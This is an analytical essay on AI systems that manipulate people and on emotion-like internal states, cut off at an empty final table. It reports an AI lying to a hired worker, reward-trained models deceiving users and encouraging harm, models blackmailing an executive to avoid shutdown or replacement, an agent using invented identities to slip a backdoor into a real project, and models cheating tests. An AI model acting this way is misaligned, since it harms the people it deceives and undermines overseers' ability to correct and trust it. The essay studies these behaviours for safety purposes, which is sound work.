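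The donation experiment gives little support for the idea that real feelings help a persuader find the right words. Some of the human canvassers probably cared about the children they were raising money for, yet people rated Claude as more empathetic and gave more after talking to it. The canvassers may have done worse because they had to type, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that rapport could matter more face to face. Their results only show that, in text, a persuader can seem more empathetic and raise more money than people who have feelings, whether or not it has feelings itself.

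### Knowing that it is a machine

One objection is that people who know they are talking to a machine should discount any emotion it displays. If a stranger begs for help, his fear is good evidence that he is in trouble, because people are seldom that frightened without cause. But a chatbot can easily produce the same words for any reason.

This applies much less to trust than to sympathy. The operator can know that her agent is software and still rely on it because its repairs have worked, just as drivers rely on satellite navigation. Only the goodwill she inferred from its friendly manner depends on what she assumes is behind its words. In Akbulut and colleagues' investment and supplement studies, participants believed they were testing an AI product, and many still changed their minds after talking to it.

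The evidence on sympathy suggests that people discount the display, but not completely. People in the robot experiment could see that Nao was a robot, and those in the companion experiments knew they were chatting with an AI, but some still made concessions. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether their partner was human, so their experiments do not test the objection directly. They cite a separate study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but people can judge an argument without knowing its source more easily than they can judge a plea.

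The best sign that pity for a machine may restrain people less than pity for a person comes from an older experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had people give what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks to a learner who made mistakes, while an experimenter urged them on. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues later repeated one version of this experiment with a robot as the learner. In Milgram's version, 40% of the participants had gone up to the highest voltage. With the robot, all the participants did, although they showed compassion for it. The comparison is rough because the two experiments took place decades apart.

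People also differ in how much they discount a robot's appeals. Among those who switched Nao off, the robot's objection considerably delayed people with more favourable attitudes to robots, but made no clear difference to how long people with very negative attitudes hesitated. A system that could choose whom to approach would have more success with people who view robots more favourably.

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically apply social rules to anything that gives a few social cues, such as language and taking turns, because for most of human history only other people gave such cues. This would explain why the discount is incomplete, and it fits people's politeness to chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish. Few of these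 users can have thought that the software would mind if they closed the window without saying goodbye.

Some concessions may also be deliberate. Someone who doubts a robot's plea but thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that it is really afraid can reasonably leave it on if she loses nothing by doing so. The same reasoning would not justify giving a software agent control of a company's computers because it says that it is frightened. None of these experiments had a machine use its distress to request something so risky, so they do not show how much a machine could obtain through sympathy alone.

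## Manipulation that AI systems chose for themselves

In the persuasion experiments described so far, researchers told the system what to argue for, even when they let it choose its tactics. In the next four cases, nobody asked for manipulation. The system had some other goal, and either it worked out that manipulating a person would help or training reinforced manipulation because it helped. The cases are in order of how strong the evidence is that the manipulation was a means to that goal, weakest first.

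### A lie to a hired worker

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself to other computers. During the test, the model could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The evaluators had prompted the model to reason aloud, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the solution.

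The worker was a resource, and briefly became an obstacle by asking the question. The excuse removed the worker's suspicion and may also have aroused some sympathy, though nobody knows which mattered. The model's reasoning about the worker covered only what to hide from them.

The model did less by itself than many retellings of the story implied. It could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions on the site. In 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell read the evaluators' fuller notes and found that a researcher had also suggested using TaskRabbit. The excuse, however, does seem to have been the model's own idea. The evaluators judged GPT-4 ineffective at the larger task of copying itself.

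One conversation can't show how often the model lies, and the evaluators did not vary the situation to see when it would. People who are asked online whether they are robots nearly always say no, and a model that learned from human text might say no only because it is imitating them. The model's written reasoning states a purpose for the excuse, which is evidence against this explanation, but a single passage is weak evidence.

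### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained fairly small language models, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, to earn good ratings from users. Another language model played the users and supplied the ratings. In one setting the trained model acted as a therapist, and in another it helped users book travel through a system that sometimes failed.

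After several rounds of training, the AI therapist encouraged users to give in to harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through. Williams and colleagues found that training reliably produced such behaviour. The training scored the systems on users' approval, so users were a means to a higher score.

The most important experiment was set up so that only 2% of the users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and give it to them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

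A made-up example shows why training would favour harmful encouragement aimed only at susceptible users. Suppose that everyone rates good advice 6, while the 2% of users who are susceptible rate harmful encouragement 9 and the rest rate it 2. Encouraging everybody averages 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14, and giving everybody good advice averages 6. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest good advice averages 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 6 = 6.06. The gain is tiny, but the ratings don't penalise the harm, so training can produce this behaviour. A company that looked only at average ratings, or read a few dozen conversations, would probably notice nothing wrong.

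This selectivity is good evidence that the harmful replies were a means to higher ratings. If training had simply lowered the model's standards, the model would have treated everyone worse. The recommender discussed earlier was also selective, since its best policy was to exploit only viewers who had a weakness.

When Williams and colleagues made trained models write out their reasoning before answering, the reasoning sometimes set out a manipulative strategy and sometimes presented the harmful advice as good for the user. A model that produces the second kind of reasoning may look concerned for the person it is harming.

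The researchers designed the simulated users to be susceptible, and real users may be harder to exploit. But a milder case occurred outside the laboratory in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

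Training selected much of the behavior in these experiments. The therapist might have learned to agree with anyone who showed certain signs, without representing ratings or planning to raise them. Its manipulation would then be a means to a goal in the same way as the cuckoo chick's begging.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that had to find a harmful tactic for themselves, without any training on the task. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model controlled a fictional company's email account and had instructions to advance American industrial competitiveness. Emails in the account revealed that an executive, Kyle, was going to wipe the model that afternoon and replace it with one that had a different goal. Other emails revealed that he was having an affair.

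Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some other models did so only rarely.

In their reasoning, the models often described Kyle as an obstacle. They identified him as the person who could stop the wipe and his affair as leverage over him. Some also wrote that blackmail was unethical or risky, so they evidently had the information that it would wrong him, but they went ahead anyway.

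Blackmail is closer to coercion than to manipulation, because Kyle would know what was happening and would have a strong reason to comply. The experiment is still relevant because a model, like a manipulator, had to work out what Kyle feared and who could use it against him in order to choose this threat.

In the main experiment, the threat to the model and the conflict between its goal and the company's plans might each have led to the blackmail. To separate them, Lynch and colleagues ran a version in which the replacement system would pursue the same goal, leaving only the threat. Many models still blackmailed Kyle. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes an earlier version of this test, in which the model blackmailed in 84% of trials even though its replacement shared its values.

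The researchers tested a conflict of goals without any threat in a related scenario, where the harmful option was to leak confidential documents to a competitor. Models from several developers leaked them. When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, the models almost always did their work without harming anyone.

The last condition shows that coming across a secret was not enough to make the models blackmail people. It is harder to explain why they did so when there was only a threat, because Omohundro's argument for self-protection gives a system no reason to resist a successor that will pursue the same goal just as well. The models may have valued their own survival for its own sake, or doubted that the successor would pursue the goal as well. They may also have continued the story as a thriller writer would. When the instructions added that the model would welcome a more capable replacement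 with the same goal, blackmail became less common but did not stop.

Anthropic researchers later steered a model's internal representations of emotion, which changed how often it blackmailed someone. Even without that result, the variations in the scenario are fairly strong evidence that the behaviour depends on what the model stands to lose.

### Invented users and a real maintainer

The strongest case involved a real person. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave several models a cybersecurity exercise that required them to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried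 to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise. The agent had wrongly concluded that this would get it into the network.

One of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had to approve the code. The agent researched the maintainers. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the agent used their past activity to estimate when one of them would be online. The agent then submitted the code, hidden in a change that also fixed a real fault, and wrote to the maintainers under invented names. According to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, it signed one report in Danish because a maintainer spoke Danish.

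An outside developer tested something else the agent had posted and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The agent denied this and altered the record of what it had submitted. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found no problem, and used the first account to thank this invented user. The maintainer refused to accept the code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts that the agent was still pressing the maintainers when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. AISI found no evidence of real harm to anyone.

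The maintainer was an obstacle who could block the code and a resource who could approve it. The agent tried to win trust rather than pity, first with a useful repair and then with the apparent agreement of an independent user. This is manipulation by the working definition, because the agent invented people to make it seem that the maintainer had a good reason to approve the code when there was none.

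Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The sequence of events supports this, since the agent first tried methods that the rules allowed, then used each new deception to deal with an obstacle, such as the maintainer's doubts or the stranger's warning. It did not go on to pursue a project of its own. Anthropic also concluded that the model had no separate goals and stayed focused on its assigned task, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

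Such behaviour was uncommon in the exercise. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Most of these actions did not involve persuading anyone, and the campaign against the maintainer occurred in a single run.

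### What the agent wrote about the maintainer

Mythos 5 often described the people it was targeting as "personas", meaning characters that AISI had made up for the exercise. If it believed this, it was acting more like a poker player bluffing than a con artist. But its reasoning was inconsistent. The Hacker News reports that shortly before submitting the code, Mythos 5 concluded that the website hosting the project was "genuinely real". Infobae adds that it called the maintainers part of the simulation while describing other people in the same conversation as real.

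AISI then tested whether the mistake explained the behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary of past work that the agent relied on just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, then let the agent continue in a simulation. They also asked it separately whether the attack would harm a real person.

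With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 trials. The instruction therefore changed its behaviour far more than the information about the person did.

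Indifference to the maintainer explains this better than a mistake about who the maintainer was. It does not establish indifference, because the model may not have recalled the harm while it was working. In many of the simulated attacks by Mythos 5 and other models, the reasoning contained no mention of possible harm to real people.

In Anthropic's own replays, the prospect of harming someone did make a large difference at first. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped in 2% of replays without edits, and in 5% when Anthropic's edits showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested that the agent's earlier steps gave it a kind of momentum. This could also explain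 why AISI's additions had so little effect, since the agent had already settled on its plan when it read them.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it whether the maintainer was real, it pointed out in 90% of its answers that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. In about half its answers, it treated the maintainer's invitation to contribute as a sign of a trap. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

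If Mythos 5 were merely bad at judging evidence, some of its mistakes would probably have counted against attacking. It also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that would let it complete its task acceptably. They suggest that training may have rewarded such reasoning because it helped models finish tasks, but they lacked the information about training to check this.

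### Contrived situations and missing alternatives

Critics of the blackmail experiments object that the emails conveniently supplied both a deadline and a scandal. The researchers had also deliberately removed better options. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 says the scenario left the model little choice but to blackmail or accept replacement, and that with more options it preferred ethical ones such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. A rate of 96% therefore means that the model would blackmail someone when nothing else seemed likely to work, and is not an estimate of how often office assistants will do so.

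A model might also blackmail because it recognises the scenario as fiction and plays a part in it. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If it were only playing a part, one would expect the opposite. However, the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and what it wrote may not have matched its internal representation of the situation.

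Much of this objection does not apply to the maintainer case. AISI had designed a technical exercise with no scandal to discover and no maintainer to deceive. The agent itself found the maintainer, a real person, on the open internet. It could also have reported that it was stuck.

Part of the objection still holds. According to Bot Mutiny, the task instructions for that run mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, so the permitted methods were very unlikely to succeed. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions. But it says the mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents in some other runs took unsanctioned actions even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

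Williams and colleagues' experiments avoid the problem differently. Their models could always give good advice instead of manipulating, and they gave it to most users. They manipulated the others because it earned a higher rating.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real cause

Three of the four cases rely partly on reasoning that a model wrote before acting. This reasoning may not show why the model acted, because a model can reach its answer in one way and write a justification that describes another. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

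This objection is serious for GPT-4's excuse to the worker, because almost all the evidence of a purpose comes from two sentences of reasoning. It is less serious for the blackmail experiments, because the rate of harmful behaviour depended on whether the model faced a threat or a conflict, and that evidence doesn't rely on what the models wrote about Kyle.

The same applies to the maintainer. AISI's August analysis used summaries of the agent's reasoning, which may have left out or distorted what mattered. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full reasoning in their later experiments, but they still relied on changing what the model knew and observing what it did. Their finding that the model attacked people it said it would harm does depend on its answers to questions, and on how those questions were worded. In one comparison, six of the seven models often attacked even though they said, when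 asked, that this would harm a real person. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention would be more direct. Researchers could tell the agent, midway through its campaign, that it had already obtained the protected data, and see whether it left the maintainer alone.

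### Describing machines as schemers

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some researchers believed that chimpanzees were composing sentences in sign language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of the signs imitated what the trainers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers risk similar errors. They criticise reliance on anecdotes, the lack of a clear theory, and descriptions that attribute human traits to models without good evidence.

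GPT-4's exchange with the worker is the kind of anecdote that *Lessons from a Chimp* criticises. As with Nim, the people running the test contributed more to the performance than was obvious at first. The later cases are better evidence because researchers compared conditions and repeated the trials. *Lessons from a Chimp* was written mostly by researchers at AISI. A year later, when AISI had to describe a model's behaviour towards a real maintainer, it used words such as "deception" and "social engineering".

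Those words need not imply an inner life. Saying that the agent invented a user who vouched for its code, and did so because approval would have advanced its task, does not imply that it felt clever or wanted to hurt anyone. The term "motivated reasoning" is riskier, because in people it suggests wanting something to be true. Järviniemi and colleagues use it more narrowly, to mean that the conclusions follow what the task requires instead of the evidence.

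It would be just as unjustified to conclude from the maintainer case that Mythos 5 was cold or callous, as if it had a person's feelings and had suppressed them. The evidence shows only that a note about harm to real people changed its behaviour early on but had little effect later.

### Newer models

Anthropic's more recent models do much better in the blackmail scenarios. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the company reported that the model almost never resorted to blackmail but often said that it might be in a test. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, it may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

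AISI's results for 2026 models raise the same difficulty. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to that target and, when it didn't, looked in its reasoning for why.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
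|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

These figures measure attacks rather than manipulation, and a model can deliver malicious code without deceiving anyone. The researchers recorded attempts to influence a human reviewer as a separate stage. Opus 4.8, for example, reached that stage in 11 of 200 trials, though it often ran out of space before the exercise ended.

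The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it expected that it couldn't, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might deliver one. The rates do rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of trials the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 have much lower rates, and in Anthropic's replays of the maintainer case, three newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. But the newer models also suspected far more often that AISI was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its trials. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at recognising a test. Their results also do not cover Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic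 model whose system card thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

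## Whether emotion-like states drive the behaviour

Researchers at Anthropic have found an internal state in one of the company's models that has some of the effects of desperation, and strengthening it made the model blackmail people more often. Manipulation by AI systems has so far looked like a means to a goal, but this finding means that "instrumental rather than emotional" may be a poor description of present models. A system can still have an incentive to manipulate without any emotion.

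### Instrumental and reactive aggression

Psychologists who study aggression have long drawn a similar contrast. Anderson and Bushman (2002), in *Human Aggression*, give the traditional definitions. Hostile (or reactive) aggression is an unplanned response to provocation. Anger drives it, and its ultimate aim is to harm the other person, as when a man punches someone for insulting him. Instrumental (or proactive) aggression is a planned way of getting something else, as when a mugger attacks someone for money.

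In 2001, Bushman and Anderson objected that real acts often have mixed motives. They proposed separating an act's immediate goal from its ultimate one. A man who throws a punch in anger and a mugger both immediately intend harm, but the mugger ultimately wants money. Someone can also have more than one ultimate goal, for example if he hits back both because he is furious and to discourage further insults.

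Research on young people suggests that the two motives are distinct but that people don't divide neatly into two types. In *Distinctiveness of Reactive and Proactive Aggression from a Variable- and Person-based Approach*, Maneiro, Argudo and Gómez-Fraguela (2022) studied 231 juvenile offenders and 321 other young people, and found that reactive and proactive aggression were separate factors. But when they sorted the participants into groups, one had little aggression, one had moderate reactive aggression and one had both kinds. No group had only proactive aggression. The wording of questionnaires may explain some of this overlap. *Do Distinct Groups of Reactively and Proactively Aggressive Children Exist?* points out that older questionnaires ask about the same act under both headings, such as hitting when angry and hitting for fun, so a child who hits a lot scores high on both.

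The traditional contrast combines whether someone planned the act, whether an emotion drove it, and whether harm was its ultimate aim, but these can vary independently. For example, a clerk might spend a week planning to blackmail his manager because he is terrified of losing his job. He would gladly leave the manager alone if he could keep his job some other way. A model that blackmails an executive might resemble this clerk, with some internal state playing the role of his fear.

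### Finding emotion concepts inside a model

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, or vector, in that space.

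Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, in which a character feels that emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The basic calculation was:

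emotion vector = average activations for that emotion's stories − average activations across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activations varied across emotionally neutral text, since those probably had little to do with emotion.

They then checked that the vectors responded to meaning. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Only the dose varied, so the user sounded equally cheerful each time. The "terrified" vector was more active in the model's later layers when the dose was a life-threatening 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg.

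The arrangement of the vectors also resembles the way people classify emotions. Its main axis correlates strongly (0.81) with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues are not surprised by this, because much simpler language software might produce a similar arrangement. The resemblance shows that the model has information about emotions, but not that this information affects what the model does.

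To test for an effect, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs and seeing how its output changes. A strength of 0.5 means that the added vector is half as long as the activations at that layer usually are. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's Elo score, a chess-style rating of the model's preferences, by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, the model would then choose that activity about 77% of the time over one it had previously liked equally. Steering with "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.

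### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time in the blackmail scenario without steering. The researchers used this version because the released one rarely blackmails anyone. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the rate rose to 72% with steering towards desperation and fell to 0% with steering in the opposite direction.

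Steering can show that a representation changes behaviour, but strong steering might have effects that the representation never has at its normal strength. Without steering, the "desperate" vector's activation still rose as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. This is only a correlation, but together with the steering results it is good evidence that the representation contributes to the behaviour.

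Moderate steering with the "angry" vector increased blackmail, so anger seems to have helped a plan that might have kept the model running. With strong steering, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage over the executive. This looks much more like hostile aggression, although the experiment does not show that the model wanted to hurt anyone. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, perhaps because it made the model less hesitant.

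The researchers found similar effects in coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than was feasible. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and fell after the trick worked. Steering towards desperation increased cheating, and steering towards calm reduced it. According to second-hand accounts, the increase was from about 5% to about 70%, but the text of Anthropic's summary gives only the direction.

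Weakening the "calm" vector made the model cheat with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but sometimes the model's reasoning still read as composed and methodical. Someone who read only that reasoning would probably call the cheating purely instrumental. In those cases the model had a state with some of the effects of desperation but didn't display it, whereas the robot and the companion apps in the other experiments displayed emotion with no matching state behind it.

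### Whose emotion the vectors represent

The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, so they don't establish that the model was in a desperate mood. While the model reads a user's message, they tend to track the user's emotions, and as it begins its reply they switch to emotions that suit the reply. In a set of prompts that called for a reply with a different emotion from the user's, the readings at the end of the message barely correlated with those just before the reply (0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted its emotional content well (0.87).

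In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) reviews evidence for states like pleasure and distress in language models. Williams notes that the study found no representation specific to the assistant's own emotions. The model uses one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's, and it reuses both sets for users, the assistant and characters in stories. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first became active when the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep his affair quiet. The vector only later represented the desperation of Alex, the email assistant that the model was playing.

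A novelist who writes about a desperate blackmailer must also have some idea of desperation, but that doesn't make the novelist desperate. Unlike the novelist, the model carries out its character's decisions, so if Alex decides to blackmail someone, the model sends the email.

The model can look back at earlier tokens, so it could keep track of a character's emotions throughout a conversation. But Sofroniew and colleagues found no activations that represent a lasting emotional state, such as the resentment that leads a person to take revenge years after an insult. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a similar distinction, accepting that models have a limited functional form of emotion but arguing that this differs from having an emotional character.

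### Whether the "loving" vector is concern

The "loving" vector rose just before the model's reply in all eight of these prompts. In some, the user was in trouble, for instance after losing a job they had held for fifteen years. In others, the user complained that the last answer was useless, or mentioned that archaeologists had found edible 3,000-year-old honey. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model prepares a caring response whatever the user's emotions are.

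This isn't concern for the user, though it might look like it, because concern responds to what is good for a person, and the age of honey doesn't affect that. Iwan Williams also notes that steering with "loving" made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Someone who is concerned for a friend will sometimes tell her unwelcome things.

But the vector's activation also rose before unwelcome advice, as when the model questioned one user's decision to put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency and urged another not to ignore chest pains. Since the vector is compatible with both frank advice and flattery, it seems closer to a warm manner than to concern. It would probably also be active if the chat assistant from earlier sections told a lonely customer that everyone would miss her.

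One example in Anthropic's account is a little closer to concern. A user asked for help increasing engagement among young people on low incomes who showed "high-spending behavior". The "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning as it recognised the harm. The activation responded to possible harm to people outside the conversation, who had no way to respond to the model. However, this is only one example, and the researchers did not test whether the anger changed how the model handled the request.

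### Emotions or situations

Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion in people, doubt that these states deserve the name "functional emotions". They argue that an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how someone responds to it. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and it lasts long enough to shape a whole episode. They accept that the model does something like interpreting a situation. But it runs through the same fixed sequence of computations at every step, and they see no evidence that it reorganises how it responds. They think the vectors represent concepts of emotions.

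The objection that such states are not emotions is mainly about what to call them. If a concept of desperation can make a model blackmail an executive, the threat to him is the same whether or not the concept qualifies as an emotion. The objection is still a reason not to assume that the model's state has all the other features of human desperation, such as narrowed attention.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a more serious challenge to the steering results by suggesting that the vectors may only be proxies for situations. People use words like "desperate" about someone who is running out of options, so stories about desperation are also stories about running out of options. Steering with the desperation vector might therefore work by making the model treat its situation as having few options left, in which case the emotion would explain nothing further.

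Peiris draws on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. In one set of tests, vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for unpleasant ones reduced them. In another, desperation preceded cheating. In a third case, when the model was attempting an impossible proof, its "desperate" vector fell as it settled on a trivial approach, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that changes in the model's situation explain all of this more simply than emotions do.

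Some of these findings would be unsurprising in people. High spirits can make people reckless and fear can make them careful, and a student who believes he has finished a proof is pleased even if the proof is wrong. The effect of the "perfectionist" vector is harder to explain through emotion, because perfectionism is a personality trait, yet the vector restrained the model in the same way the paranoia vector did. Perhaps both made the model treat the situation as one that called for care.

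Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it had done. The system card reports that a different method, which did not start from emotion words, found representations of concealment and strategic manipulation in those episodes. If the emotion vectors were inactive during these episodes, monitoring a model for desperation would miss some of the behaviour closest to manipulating people.

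### Replications in other models

Other researchers have found similar representations in models that anyone can download. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) recovered the axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions in two of these models, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a reproduction with Llama 3.1 8B met nine of its eleven criteria, but steering had the opposite of the expected effect in one test.

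Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found that emotion vectors were less clearly separated in the small models he tested. Even opposites such as "happy" and "sad" had somewhat similar vectors. Steering still worked, and a separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in the text in 37 of 40 comparisons. But changing the tone of a text is a much smaller effect than changing whether a model decides to blackmail someone.

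*Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models*, a replication published on a company's website, repeated the blackmail test on Gemma4-31B. Without steering, the model blackmailed in 86% of trials, and steering had only modest effects. Steering could have raised that rate by at most 14 percentage points, but it could have lowered it by much more. So the evidence that models represent emotions is considerably stronger than the evidence that these representations have a large effect on blackmail in models generally.

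### Imitating fictional machines

A model might also blackmail an executive because a machine in a story would do so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of explanation for Anthropic's earlier models. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which did not teach them how to behave when they controlled an email account. Kutasov and colleagues think the models therefore treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned about AI from human writing, including science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic mostly blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

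Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but they think this is unlikely because further reinforcement learning made the models behave better. In a related test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name should make no difference to a system that is only working out how to reach its goal, but it would matter if safety training had taught the model mainly how a character called Claude behaves.

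The researchers then tried several kinds of training. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI passing up similar opportunities reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also contained reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which the AI advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma worked as well as the best of these examples, using about 1/28 as much text.

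In another experiment, researchers trained models on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

This supports the imitation explanation but does not prove it, because good examples might improve a model's behaviour whatever caused the bad behaviour. The stories also portrayed characters who stayed calm in difficult conversations and kept their self-criticism under control. The stories might have worked by changing how the model represents a character's emotions under pressure. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know whether these portrayals were necessary.

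### Three explanations of one threat

Goal-directed reasoning, imitation and functional emotion can all produce the same threat, and the model's written reasoning often fits all three. In one example, the model wrote that being shut down would end its ability to serve American interests, so it had to use the executive's affair to prevent the shutdown. This follows from the goal in its instructions, but the model could also have been imitating a machine in a thriller or acting from something like desperation. Each explanation implies that different factors should change the behaviour.

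| Explanation | What should change the behaviour | Evidence from the blackmail experiments and related tests |
|---|---|---|
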